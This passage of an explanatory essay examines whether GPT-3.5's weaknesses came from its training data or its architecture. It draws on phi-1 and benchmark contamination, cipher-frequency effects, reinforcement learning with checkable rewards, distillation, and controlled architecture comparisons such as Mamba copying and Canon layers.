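A 1.3-billion-weight transformer called phi-1 was trained on the first two parts and then on the exercises. Its first attempt was correct on 50.6% of HumanEval's 164 problems. GPT-3.5 scored 47% in Gunasekar and colleagues' comparison and 48.1% in OpenAI's report.

Neither model size nor computation can account for this, because the network had less than a hundredth as many weights as GPT-3 and trained on about 50 billion tokens, counting repeats, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion. Its architecture was also conventional. Comparisons within the study are even more informative because the network stayed the same while the text changed. A model with 350 million weights levelled off at 12.2% on unfiltered code, even after about 200 billion tokens. It reached 17.7% on the selected code with far less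 training, 20.1% with the textbooks added, and 45% after the exercises. For the larger model, the exercises raised the score from 29% to 51%.

Microsoft's follow-up, *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), made a similar comparison. A model of phi-1's size trained only on filtered web text scored 17.2%, while phi-1.5, trained mainly on synthetic textbooks, scored close to phi-1. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reports that synthetic textbooks make better training data when they are organised like a whole book.

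Still, phi-1 didn't gain an ability that GPT-3.5 entirely lacked. It solved four to six more problems out of 164, which could easily be chance, and GPT-3.5 had written the textbooks and exercises in phi-1's training data. The experiment does show that suitable text can teach a much smaller network to write short Python functions about as well as GPT-3.5. But phi-1 could do little besides write Python, and its performance dropped sharply when a prompt contained grammatical mistakes.

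### Did phi-1 see the exam in advance?

The exercises had the same form as HumanEval problems, a description of a function followed by the code, which raised the suspicion that GPT-3.5 had reproduced some of the test problems. Gunasekar and colleagues first looked for shared runs of 13 words and found four, all coincidental. They then used a stricter check that compared the meaning and structure of the programs, and retrained phi-1 without the exercises that closely matched a test problem. They compared the retrained model with StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion weights.

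| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained without the matches | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 with a close match in the exercises | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 93 without a close match | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

The researchers also tried a looser definition of a match, which led them to remove 40% of the exercises. The retrained model scored 45.1%, still ahead of StarCoder, and they concluded that contamination didn't explain phi-1's results.

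The overall score does hold up, but the table shows that nearly all of phi-1's advantage over StarCoder came from problems that resembled the exercises. On the other 93, the original phi-1 did slightly worse. A separate team at Microsoft wrote 50 unusual problems that neither model could have seen, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. A one-point difference on 50 problems is too small to support Gunasekar and colleagues' claim that phi-1 scored significantly higher. Matching a model twelve times its size is impressive, but it's a more modest result than the HumanEval scores suggest.

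*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much near-copies of a test can inflate a score. Training an open model with 13 billion weights on reworded HumanEval problems raised its score on the test from 36.0% to 81.1%, above GPT-4's 67.0%. The usual search for shared runs of words did not detect the overlap. The paper also reports reworded HumanEval problems, equivalent to 12.8% of the test, in a separate set of exercises written by GPT-3.5. This can happen unintentionally, because a model that has seen a test can reproduce it when asked for practice problems.

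Models trained on ordinary code have the same problem. According to *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024), the HumanEval score of StarCoder's base model drops from 30.5% to 22.6% when problems with exact matches in its training data are excluded. Both phi-1's and StarCoder's scores are probably too high, so comparing them may be fairer than it looks.

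The dispute continued with phi-1's successors. The researcher Susan Zhang reported that phi-1.5 solved mathematics problems perfectly in a benchmark's own format but made mistakes when the format changed slightly. Maini was concerned that Microsoft had chosen 20,000 topics for the synthetic text, because a developer who knows what a test covers can choose topics to suit it without copying any questions. Maini also found that phi-1.5 was much worse at predicting ordinary text than an older model of the same size. It even did worse than a similar-sized model at explaining internet slang, on examples that GPT-4 had written.

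*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new word problems in the style of GSM-8K. The later model phi-2 scored 56.9% on GSM-8K and 49.5% on GSM1k. Familiarity with the older test had apparently helped, but most of the skill carried over to the new problems. By the time of the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft was checking its data against HumanEval, GSM-8K and many other tests for shared runs of 13 and 7 words, a method that catches copied problems more reliably than rewritten ones.

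There is some evidence that training on the exercises made phi-1 better at tasks they didn't cover. The exercises used only basic Python libraries, but the model also became better at writing small games and windows with buttons, which require other libraries. Gunasekar and colleagues suspect that the exercises helped the model organise knowledge from its earlier training. They support this with a few selected examples, so it's hard to say how general the effect is.

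### Shifting letters by three but not by two

The most direct evidence that training text shaped GPT-3.5's failures comes from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three other models on pairs of tasks that are about equally complicated but differ greatly in how often they appear on the web.

One of the tasks was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The three most common shifts in a large sample of web text are 13, which web forums use to hide spoilers and puzzle hints; three, which Julius Caesar used; and one, the obvious textbook example. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these shifts but fewer than 3% with any other. GPT-3.5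 also did much better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

Other tasks gave similar results:

- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were reasonably good at computing (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but poor at computing (7/5)x + 31.
- All five models were much better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters.
- All five sorted words better in alphabetical order than in reverse, which is about 150 times rarer on the web.
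- In Pig Latin, a children's code that moves the start of a word to the end, GPT-4 got 42% right with the most common set of rules and 23% with a rare one.

A lack of layers can't explain these differences. A network that can shift letters by three in a single pass has enough depth to shift them by two. The models also passed a spelling test, so they knew which letters their tokens contained. The number of examples does differ, though McCoy and colleagues inferred this from samples of web text and didn't retrain any model to confirm it. Zhou and colleagues' addition experiment is closer to a controlled test because it changed only how often long carries occurred.

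The training objective also played a part. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages with a shift of 13 when the answer was a likely English sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second is how common such an answer is in text generally. Only one answer fits a cipher exactly, so the second factor shouldn't matter. But if the model estimates the fit only roughly, several answers remain possible, and it favours the most common one. For example, when GPT-4 decoded a sentence in which people's names "were chanted" for security reasons, it wrote that they "were changed". More cipher examples would make the estimate more exact, so on this account better data could reduce an error that the objective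 encourages.

Invented facts follow a related pattern. When McCoy and colleagues asked for the birthdays of public figures, all five models did much worse on people whose names appear less often in text. A birthday can't be worked out from a name, so a model has to learn it from its training text. More text about obscure people would presumably have helped GPT-3.5.

Larger models and better prompts raised the scores without removing the pattern. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on almost every task but still favored common variants, even when it wrote out its steps for the ciphers. All five models predate reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, so the scores themselves are out of date.

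The results support the argument in that text with more examples of a shift of two would very likely have taught GPT-4 to decode it, and a developer could easily supply examples of all 25 shifts. They also count against it, because anyone who understands a shift of three can already do a shift of two, and no corpus can contain every linear function. For tasks like these, a model needs to learn the general method from a few cases. Claude 3, the Anthropic model in the study, did well on some of the rare shifts, so it may have come closer to learning the general method. Anthropic hasn't published its training data, and outsiders can't tell whether better text, a larger model or later training made the difference.

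## How did later models get past GPT-3.5, and does reinforcement learning count as data?

Some developers of GPT-3.5's successors publish their designs, and a few of the best open models are fairly similar in design to GPT-3. The bigger change is a new stage of training, in which the model practises on problems that a program can mark. How well the argument about GPT-3.5 holds up depends partly on whether that practice counts as data.

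### Where the old weaknesses stand

Later models are much better than GPT-3.5 at mathematics and programming. GPT-3.5 got the lowest possible grade on a school calculus exam. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open model released in August 2025, solved 92.5% of the problems in that year's AIME, a qualifying round for the US Mathematical Olympiad. On the programming-contest site Codeforces, gpt-oss-120b was rated 2463, compared with 260 for GPT-3.5 in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Newer open models perform even better.

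One arithmetic slip makes an AIME answer wrong, although the exam doesn't test long multiplication directly. Users can set gpt-oss-120b to low, medium or high effort, which changes how much working it writes, and can give it tools such as a Python interpreter.

| Effort | AIME 2025 without tools | AIME 2025 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.4% | 72.9% |
| Medium | 80.0% | 91.6% |
| High | 92.5% | 97.9% |

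Every row uses the same weights, so 42 points of the score without tools come from longer reasoning. Tools add 22 points at low effort but only 5 at high effort, which suggests that a model with enough room to reason makes few mistakes that tools could have prevented.

Models' planning ability has changed just as much. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 newly generated tasks, such as stacking blocks and routing trucks, and checked every plan with a program. A second version of the test replaced all the meaningful names with random strings.

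| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

These tasks are much harder than those in PlanBench, the test on which early models failed. PlanBench's block puzzles have at most five blocks and need at most 16 moves, while the new ones have up to 477 blocks and can take over a thousand moves. The planning programs still need much less computing, often finishing in seconds on one processor.

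Familiarity with the puzzles doesn't seem to explain Gemini's results. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight task types despite the random strings. Its total fell by seven on both groups, from 104 to 97 on those four types and from 141 to 134 on the four it never recognised.

Results on PlanBench vary between models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested four of its datasets, two of which use disguised names. Without help, Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% and GPT-5-mini 76.6%. Planning from pictures is harder. On the similarly named *Plan-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0 on multi-step planning and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.9, though misread images may account for some of the errors.

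The planning results are also relevant to the dispute about accumulating errors, because Corrêa and colleagues found that models can produce valid plans of more than 200 steps. If errors are independent, a model needs about 99.65% accuracy per step to complete a 200-step plan half the time. Douglas and Bricken's prediction that the error rate would keep falling has held up well, although the drop came from new kinds of training as well as larger models.

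Invented facts have been harder to eliminate. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% of SimpleQA's roughly four thousand short factual questions correctly and 78.2% incorrectly, and declined to answer the other 5%. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 94% of the time. OpenAI attributes the low accuracy to the model's size, since smaller models know less.

Knowing more facts and admitting ignorance are separate abilities. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports results for an open model on AA-Omniscience, a test that scores the two separately. The open model was much better than three leading closed models at avoiding invented answers, but all three gave more correct answers. This fits von Werra's point that a model has to learn the limits of its own knowledge, which no outside text can describe.

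Later models can partly work around GPT-3.5's inability to remember earlier conversations. Some now accept a million tokens at once, nearly 500 times GPT-3's window, so the input can include text from those conversations. But rereading that text doesn't teach it to the model, whose weights normally still stay fixed after training.

### How close the new designs are to GPT-3

OpenAI describes the gpt-oss models as transformers that build on the GPT-2 and GPT-3 architectures. Like GPT-3, gpt-oss-120b alternates full-attention layers with layers that use only nearby text. It has 36 layers to GPT-3's 96, and its vectors have 2,880 numbers instead of 12,288. It has 117 billion weights and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, while GPT-3 uses all 175 billion of its weights. If GPT-3.5 had GPT-3's dimensions, a shortage of layers or weights can't have kept it from solving these mathematics problems.

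Training computation did increase. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, roughly five to ten times the computation GPT-3 needed, depending on how efficiently the chips ran. The training text also grew, from 300 billion tokens to "trillions".

The model needs so few weights per token because it uses mixture-of-experts layers. In each layer, 128 smaller networks called experts replace the single feed-forward network. A small matrix scores every expert for the current token, and the layer runs only the top four and adds their outputs in proportion to their scores. The experts hold about 98% of the model's weights. This design lets a model store more information, such as facts, without a matching rise in computation, but it adds no sequential steps.

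Other changes reduce the computation that attention needs for long texts. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its designs, says that its V4 models retain the transformer architecture (DeepSeek, 2026). Their attention layers first merge the stored keys and values of each group of neighbouring positions into a single entry. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the smaller model, V4-Flash, then uses these entries in two ways. In 21 layers, attention reads only the 512 entries that a quick scoring step ranks as most relevant. The other 20 layers merge 128 positions into each entry and read all the entries, or about 7,800 for a million tokens.

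With a million tokens in its context window, the larger V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for keys and values. DeepSeek (2026) reduced this memory further in V4.1-Flash, to 890 bytes per token, or less than a gigabyte for a million tokens. The company's first model needed 437 times as much.

Compressed and sparse attention mainly reduce computation rather than add abilities, since they give a layer less information than full attention does. But the amount of computation required affects which abilities are feasible. The smaller gpt-oss-20b writes more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem on average, ten times what fits in GPT-3's window. With full attention, a chain that long requires about 95 times as many comparisons between positions as a full GPT-3 window. GPT-3 also has a separate learned vector for each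 of its 2,048 positions and none for later positions. The gpt-oss models instead rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and OpenAI extended this method to 131,072 tokens. So GPT-3's architecture prevented it from using chains this long, regardless of its training data.

Linear attention is a larger departure from the transformer. Instead of keeping every earlier key and value, the layer keeps one matrix S of fixed size as its memory. In a common version, called the delta rule, the layer updates the matrix at each token:

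S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

Here k is the token's key, scaled to length one, v is its value, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Sk is what the memory currently returns for k, and the update moves it a fraction β of the way towards v. Each update builds on the previous one, so the layer can perform as many sequential steps as there are tokens, while an ordinary attention layer performs a fixed number.

This recurrence can change what a network can represent in a single pass, depending on the form of the update. In the light-switch problem, every flip has to reverse the stored state. With β between 0 and 1, this update can fade or overwrite the old contents but can't reverse their sign. *Complex KDA* (2026) is an attempt to extend what such layers can express.

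Most large models that use linear attention are hybrids that also include full attention layers, which can retrieve exact details that the linear layers' fixed-size memory may have lost. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes Qwen3.5, which follows every three linear layers with one full attention layer. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI found the same ratio worked best for Kimi Linear, an earlier hybrid, when it compared mixtures at equal computation.

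Moonshot's largest model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights and builds on the same kind of linear attention. Its layers also draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers instead of adding them all equally. In its announcement, published under the name Kimi, the company claims that K3 improves about 2.5 times as much as its predecessor from a given amount of computation. It credits this gain to the new design and to better training and data recipes together, so the figure doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of data. Moonshot didn't disclose its training datasets at launch, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

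But recurrence wasn't necessary to get past GPT-3.5. Neither gpt-oss-120b nor the DeepSeek models use linear attention, and DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash reasons about as well as Kimi K3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published the designs of their strongest closed models, so outsiders can't tell, for example, how much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead in planning comes from its architecture.

### Practising on problems with checkable answers

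DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, made the new training stage widely known. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts by rewarding the good ones. Earlier chatbots used people's ratings as the reward. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer instead:

1. The training program picks a problem whose answer it knows, or code for which it has tests.
2. The model writes several solutions. It chooses tokens at random according to its probabilities, so the solutions differ.
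3. The checker gives each solution a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The program subtracts the group's average reward from r and divides by the standard deviation. This gives the solution's advantage.
5. The optimiser makes every token in a solution with a positive advantage more likely and every token in one with a negative advantage less likely. A limit keeps each change small.
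6. The updated model attempts new problems.

Suppose two of eight solutions are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time succeeds at least once in eight tries only 8% of the time, so this method needs problems the model can already solve occasionally.

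In the *DeepSeek-R1* report, DeepSeek first applied this procedure to a model that had only learned to predict text, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or to 86.7% when it took the most common answer from many attempts. The architecture and the original training corpus did not change, so the 55-point gain came from the procedure alone.

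The resulting model, R1-Zero, gave badly formatted answers that mixed languages, and training it with reinforcement learning alone was slow, according to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). DeepSeek therefore added a stage of training on prepared examples when it built R1.

Developers have since used much the same procedure. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those behind its closed model o3. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match their probabilities on text the single model generated. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek reports no new algorithms in these later stages and attributes all substantive changes there to the data pipeline, which automatically generates tasks and environments. This strongly supports a broad view of data, although V4.1-Flash also had a new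 architecture and a new training corpus.

### Does practice create abilities or select them?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, the trained model should still solve more problems than the original when k is large.

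Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

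Lucky guesses don't explain the mathematics results either. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 word problems that it rarely got right and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them. The base model also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes good solutions more likely but does not add new ways of reasoning.

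This is a demanding definition of a new ability. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts, but someone who needs one answer and can't check it would hardly say that the model can solve it. Premise 2 of the original argument has a similar weakness, since good weights could exist without training finding them. Here the model can produce good solutions, but its first answer is rarely one of them.

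The simplest reply is that most experiments stopped too early. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. They tried to keep its answers varied, because training usually makes them more alike. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed however many attempts it had. The model improved most on tasks where the original did worst. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that presenting training problems in a planned order produces gains beyond the base model.

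Later experiments suggest that both sides are partly right. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 word problems that a small model had answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Most of the benefit of short training came from better formatting, but longer training also improved reasoning modestly.

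*Select and Improve* (2026) controlled which strategies models knew before reinforcement learning. The researchers used two types of artificial problem, one suited to reasoning forwards and the other to reasoning backwards, and first trained models on worked examples of one strategy or both. With reinforcement learning, models that had seen one strategy extended it from problems of two to five steps to problems of six to nine, but they hardly improved on the type that needed the other strategy. The model that had seen both learned to choose between them.

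The way reinforcement learning works gives some reason to expect this. Apart from the problems themselves, each attempt adds at most one bit of outside information, namely whether the answer was right. In one of Yue and colleagues' setups, a batch of 128 problems with eight attempts each provides at most 1,024 bits, about as much as a line or two of text. That is enough to choose between strategies the model already uses, but a strategy it lacks has to arise by chance in its attempts. Over many rounds, chance discoveries can still add up to large improvements, because each success changes what the model tries next. AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman chess using only the rules and the results of its own games.

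### What a thousand examples can teach

If the base model already contains most of the ability, a few good examples might be enough to bring it out. Two papers from early 2025 tested this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model that Alibaba had trained on about 18 trillion tokens. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained it further on 1,000 problems with long written solutions. It scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, or 57% when the researchers made it continue where it would otherwise have stopped. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues reached 57% with 817 examples. Neither team used reinforcement learning on its own model.

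A few million tokens can teach a model that already knows mathematics to write at length and check its steps, but they can't teach mathematics from scratch. Consistent with this, *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that base models can perform individual complex reasoning steps before any such training.

*LIMO* also contains the most informative comparison for the argument about GPT-3.5. Its researchers trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of about the same size and a similar design, on the same examples. It scored about 10% on the AIME, compared with 57% for the newer Qwen2.5 model. The main difference was the earlier training, which for Qwen2.5 included much more text and better mathematics. Chat training also differed, so the corpus may not account for the whole gap, but this is some of the best evidence that a corpus can determine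 how much later training achieves.

Reasoning models had written many of the solutions in these small datasets, so the data carried some of the results of earlier reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found that training on another model's solutions, called distillation, can improve a model in a way they say reinforcement learning can't. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights that had trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model however many attempts each was given. DeepSeek needed only text and next-token prediction to teach the smaller model, but it first needed a larger model and a checker to produce that text.

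### If generated solutions are data, what does the argument exclude?

The success of reasoning models may support the argument about GPT-3.5, depending on whether a model's own attempts and the checker's results count as data.

If a model's own attempts during reinforcement learning don't count as data, the corpus wasn't the whole obstacle. R1-Zero gained 55 points on the AIME with no new text from outside, so a large part of the improvement came from a different objective and from the computation spent on attempts. If data in this narrow sense were the only limit, a model trained only to predict text that people wrote would match a reasoning model once the text was good enough.

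Current results don't support that for single answers, where base models remain far behind. They fit a weaker version better, in which the corpus sets a ceiling and reinforcement learning brings the model closer to it. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) express a similar view in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of the theory of language models, writing that data "fundamentally define the limit of a model's potential capabilities". Yue and colleagues' results fit the weaker version, while *ProRL* counts against it. This version is also becoming harder to test. Qwen2.5's developers had already added generated mathematics to its training text, so even a base model may have learned from another model's solutions.

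If a model's own attempts at problems count as data, the history fits well with the claim that training data set GPT-3.5's limits. The gpt-oss models kept most of GPT-3's architecture and overcame that model's weaknesses in mathematics with more text and with practice on checked problems. But a defender of the claim can stretch this broad definition of data until no result would count against it.

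The broad reading is still testable if its defenders keep data separate from the objective. Suppose a developer saves every successful solution from a reinforcement learning run and trains a fresh copy of the base model on them by ordinary next-token prediction. If the solutions alone matter, the copy should be about as good as the model trained with reinforcement learning. The distillation results suggest it would be, although they usually involve a stronger teacher and a smaller student. If the copy falls well short, learning from failures, or from attempts at the model's current level, contributes something that the saved text doesn't contain.

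The broad reading also predicts that a transformer will learn any task that has a reliable checker and a supply of problems at the right difficulty. It would count against this reading if transformers kept failing at such a task while another design learned it from the same examples. The simple patterns on which LSTMs generalised and transformers didn't are small examples of this. The broad reading can therefore be tested, and its strongest form is probably false.

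Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind of training on GPT-3.5, which would show how much of the difference was due to the old corpus. The model got more than half of three-digit multiplications right, so a checker would have had plenty of correct answers to reward. It solved none of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 planning tasks, so training on tasks that hard would have had no successes to reinforce. To learn planning, it would have needed to start with much easier tasks or a better corpus.

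## What changes when the data stay fixed and the architecture or objective changes?

The most direct way to test whether architecture matters is to train different networks on the same examples. If the data alone determined what a model learns, the networks should have similar abilities. Most of these experiments use small networks and artificial tasks, because few groups can afford to train a large language model several times to compare designs.

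### Which networks learn from examples in the prompt?

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sequences of handwritten characters from many alphabets to find out where in-context learning comes from. Each sequence showed eight labeled characters, then a ninth whose label the network had to predict.

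Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could succeed by memorising the labels in its weights. But in some sequences, called bursty, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could look up its label there instead. The final test used two characters that the network had never seen, with labels assigned at random, so it could succeed only by looking up the labels in the sequence.

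The transformer learned to look up answers only when the data were bursty and contained many different characters, each rare. Ordinary text has both properties, since an unusual name tends to appear several times on one page and then not again for thousands of pages. When the researchers made some characters much more common than others, roughly matching how word frequencies vary in English, the transformer memorised the common characters and could still look up new ones.

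Chan and colleagues then replaced the transformer with two kinds of recurrent network, matched for depth, number of weights and vector size. They trained these on the same sequences with many training settings, but no run did better than chance on new characters. They concluded that in-context learning needs both the right data and the right architecture.

The second half of that conclusion was too strong. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, repeated the experiment with 13 architectures and 1,512 training runs. All three types of recurrent network tested learned to look up answers in their best runs, and only one design, a simple convolutional network, never did. But the recurrent networks still failed on average, and the researchers attributed the successes to lucky settings. RetNet, a newer alternative to the transformer, succeeded in 2 of 108 runs.

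Most of these architectures can represent in-context learning, but they differ greatly in how often they learn it in training. Even two transformers differed when half the training sequences were bursty. The one with Llama 2's design tended strongly to look up answers, while the one with GPT-2's design did not. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause is how the two designs encode positions.

### Copying from the prompt

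Transformers are much better at copying a passage from the prompt than some of the main alternative architectures. A transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier position, so its memory grows with the text. A state-space model such as Mamba processes the text in order and compresses it into a memory of fixed size, so long texts take less compute.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that this saving limits how much text a model can copy. A memory of M bits has only 2ᴹ possible states, so it can lead to at most 2ᴹ different copies. An alphabet of D letters allows Dᴸ strings of length L. Once Dᴸ is more than twice 2ᴹ, the model must get more than half of the strings wrong. A two-layer transformer avoids this limit by searching the prompt. It takes the last few letters it has written, finds the same letters in the original, and writes the letter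 that follows them. This works unless the same run of letters occurs twice in the original.

Jelassi and colleagues then trained models with about 160 million weights to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-memory model. In a second experiment, they trained the models on strings of up to 50 letters until the models copied them perfectly. On longer strings, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually.

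The proof doesn't explain these results, because a random string of 300 letters contains about 1,400 bits, and a memory of 1,000 ordinary 32-bit numbers could hold more than twenty times that. Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, suspected that training was the problem. They kept the architecture and data the same but chose starting weights that let Mamba's layers imitate attention more easily, and Mamba then learned to copy with much less trouble.

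The difference also shows up in models trained on real text. Jelassi and colleagues put a phone book in the prompt and asked for one person's number. Pythia, a family of transformers, did far better than Mamba models of similar size, even though Mamba was better at predicting ordinary text.

### Telling the network which column a digit is in

Zhou and colleagues used labels in the text to show which digits of a sum belong together. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, supplied the same information through the network. The usual position encodings don't directly show that two digits belong in the same column, so McLeish and colleagues used Abacus embeddings, which count from the start of each number. They wrote every number with its units first, so both units digits got position 1, both tens digits got position 2, and so on.

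During training, the count began at a random value between 1 and 100. This let the network learn about high positions even though no number in the training set had more than 20 digits.

Networks with these embeddings averaged 92.9% accuracy on sums longer than any in training, with numbers of up to 100 digits. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when the researchers also made the network reuse its layers and gave every layer direct access to the original input. The best models could add 120-digit numbers, which are six times as long as those in training, compared with a previous record of two and a half times.

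Labels in the text are a less convenient remedy because they double the length of the answer. McLeish and colleagues also cite results that vary widely with the random starting weights, with some networks nearly perfect on 100-digit sums and others getting no 90-digit sums right.

So a change to either the text or the position encoding can fix the same weakness. McLeish and colleagues describe their method as a change to "the data representation", although position encoding is usually considered part of the architecture.

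### Following a chain of facts

In the earlier question about the profession of John's mother, both facts were in the prompt. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues tested whether small transformers could instead answer such two-step questions from facts stored in their weights, in a single pass. They trained the models on invented facts and on some of the two-step questions that those facts could answer.

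After training for far longer than it took to fit the examples, the models could answer new two-step questions, but only if the facts involved had already appeared in other two-step questions. They failed when the facts had appeared only on their own. Wang and colleagues traced this failure to where the models stored the facts. The models did the first lookup in their lower layers and the second in their upper layers, so any fact used in the second step had to be stored in the upper layers too. Nothing in training led the models to store a fact there if no two-step question had used it.

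The researchers then made the lower and upper layers share the same weights, so a fact stored in one was available in the other. With the same training data, the model began to answer questions that combined facts it had only seen separately. A developer could also have added two-step questions about every fact to the training data, but the number of such questions grows much faster than the number of facts.

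### Canon layers

In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the most thorough study of this kind, Meta researcher Zeyuan Allen-Zhu argues that comparisons on real text are too noisy at the scale most academics can afford. With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of text, changing only the random seed can move a benchmark score by 2 to 4 points, as much as many published improvements. Models of this size also fail at the simplest two-step reasoning. When given three people's birth years and told which other people were born in the same years, they guessed the others' birth years.

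He therefore designed five artificial tasks and trained every network on the same examples, in the same order, for the same number of steps. The task that tests depth of reasoning gives the model a shuffled list of links, such as B→C, A→D, C→A, D→B, and asks which item comes a certain number of steps after another. In this example, C comes three steps after A, because the chain runs A, D, B, C. The model must answer immediately, because writing down each item would reduce the task to a series of single lookups.

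Even one lookup is awkward for a transformer. When the model reads "A→D", the position holding A can't see the D that follows it. One attention layer first has to carry A's identity forward to D's position, and a second can then search for A and find D there. Allen-Zhu's remedy is a small component called a Canon layer, which mixes each position's vector h with those of the three positions before it:

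h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃

Here t is the position, the w's are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. This component can go in up to four places in each transformer layer. Using all four increases the number of weights by less than 0.5%, but a simple implementation makes a model with 1.3 billion weights 12% to 21% slower.

The table gives the improvement in a standard transformer. It also compares transformers with three designs that use a fixed-size memory (Mamba2 and two forms of linear attention), after Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to all of them.

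| What the model must do | Gain from Canon layers | Transformers against fixed-memory designs |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a chain of links | 2 to 4 times as many steps | Transformers manage 2 to 4 times as many steps |
| List everything that an item depends on | About 30% larger problems | Similar, with Mamba2 behind |
| Memorise invented biographies | 10–15% more facts | Fixed-memory designs store about 40% more |
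| Calculate with memorised tables | About 30% longer sums | Similar, with the simplest linear attention behind |
| Write sentences in an artificial grammar | A measurable gain | Transformers with position encoding do best |

The gain on chains of links is surprisingly large. In one version of the task, with chains of up to eight steps, the ordinary transformer scored close to zero even on four-step questions. With Canon layers, it got more than half of the eight-step questions right. A Canon layer saves the network at most one attention layer, which can't account for the gain.

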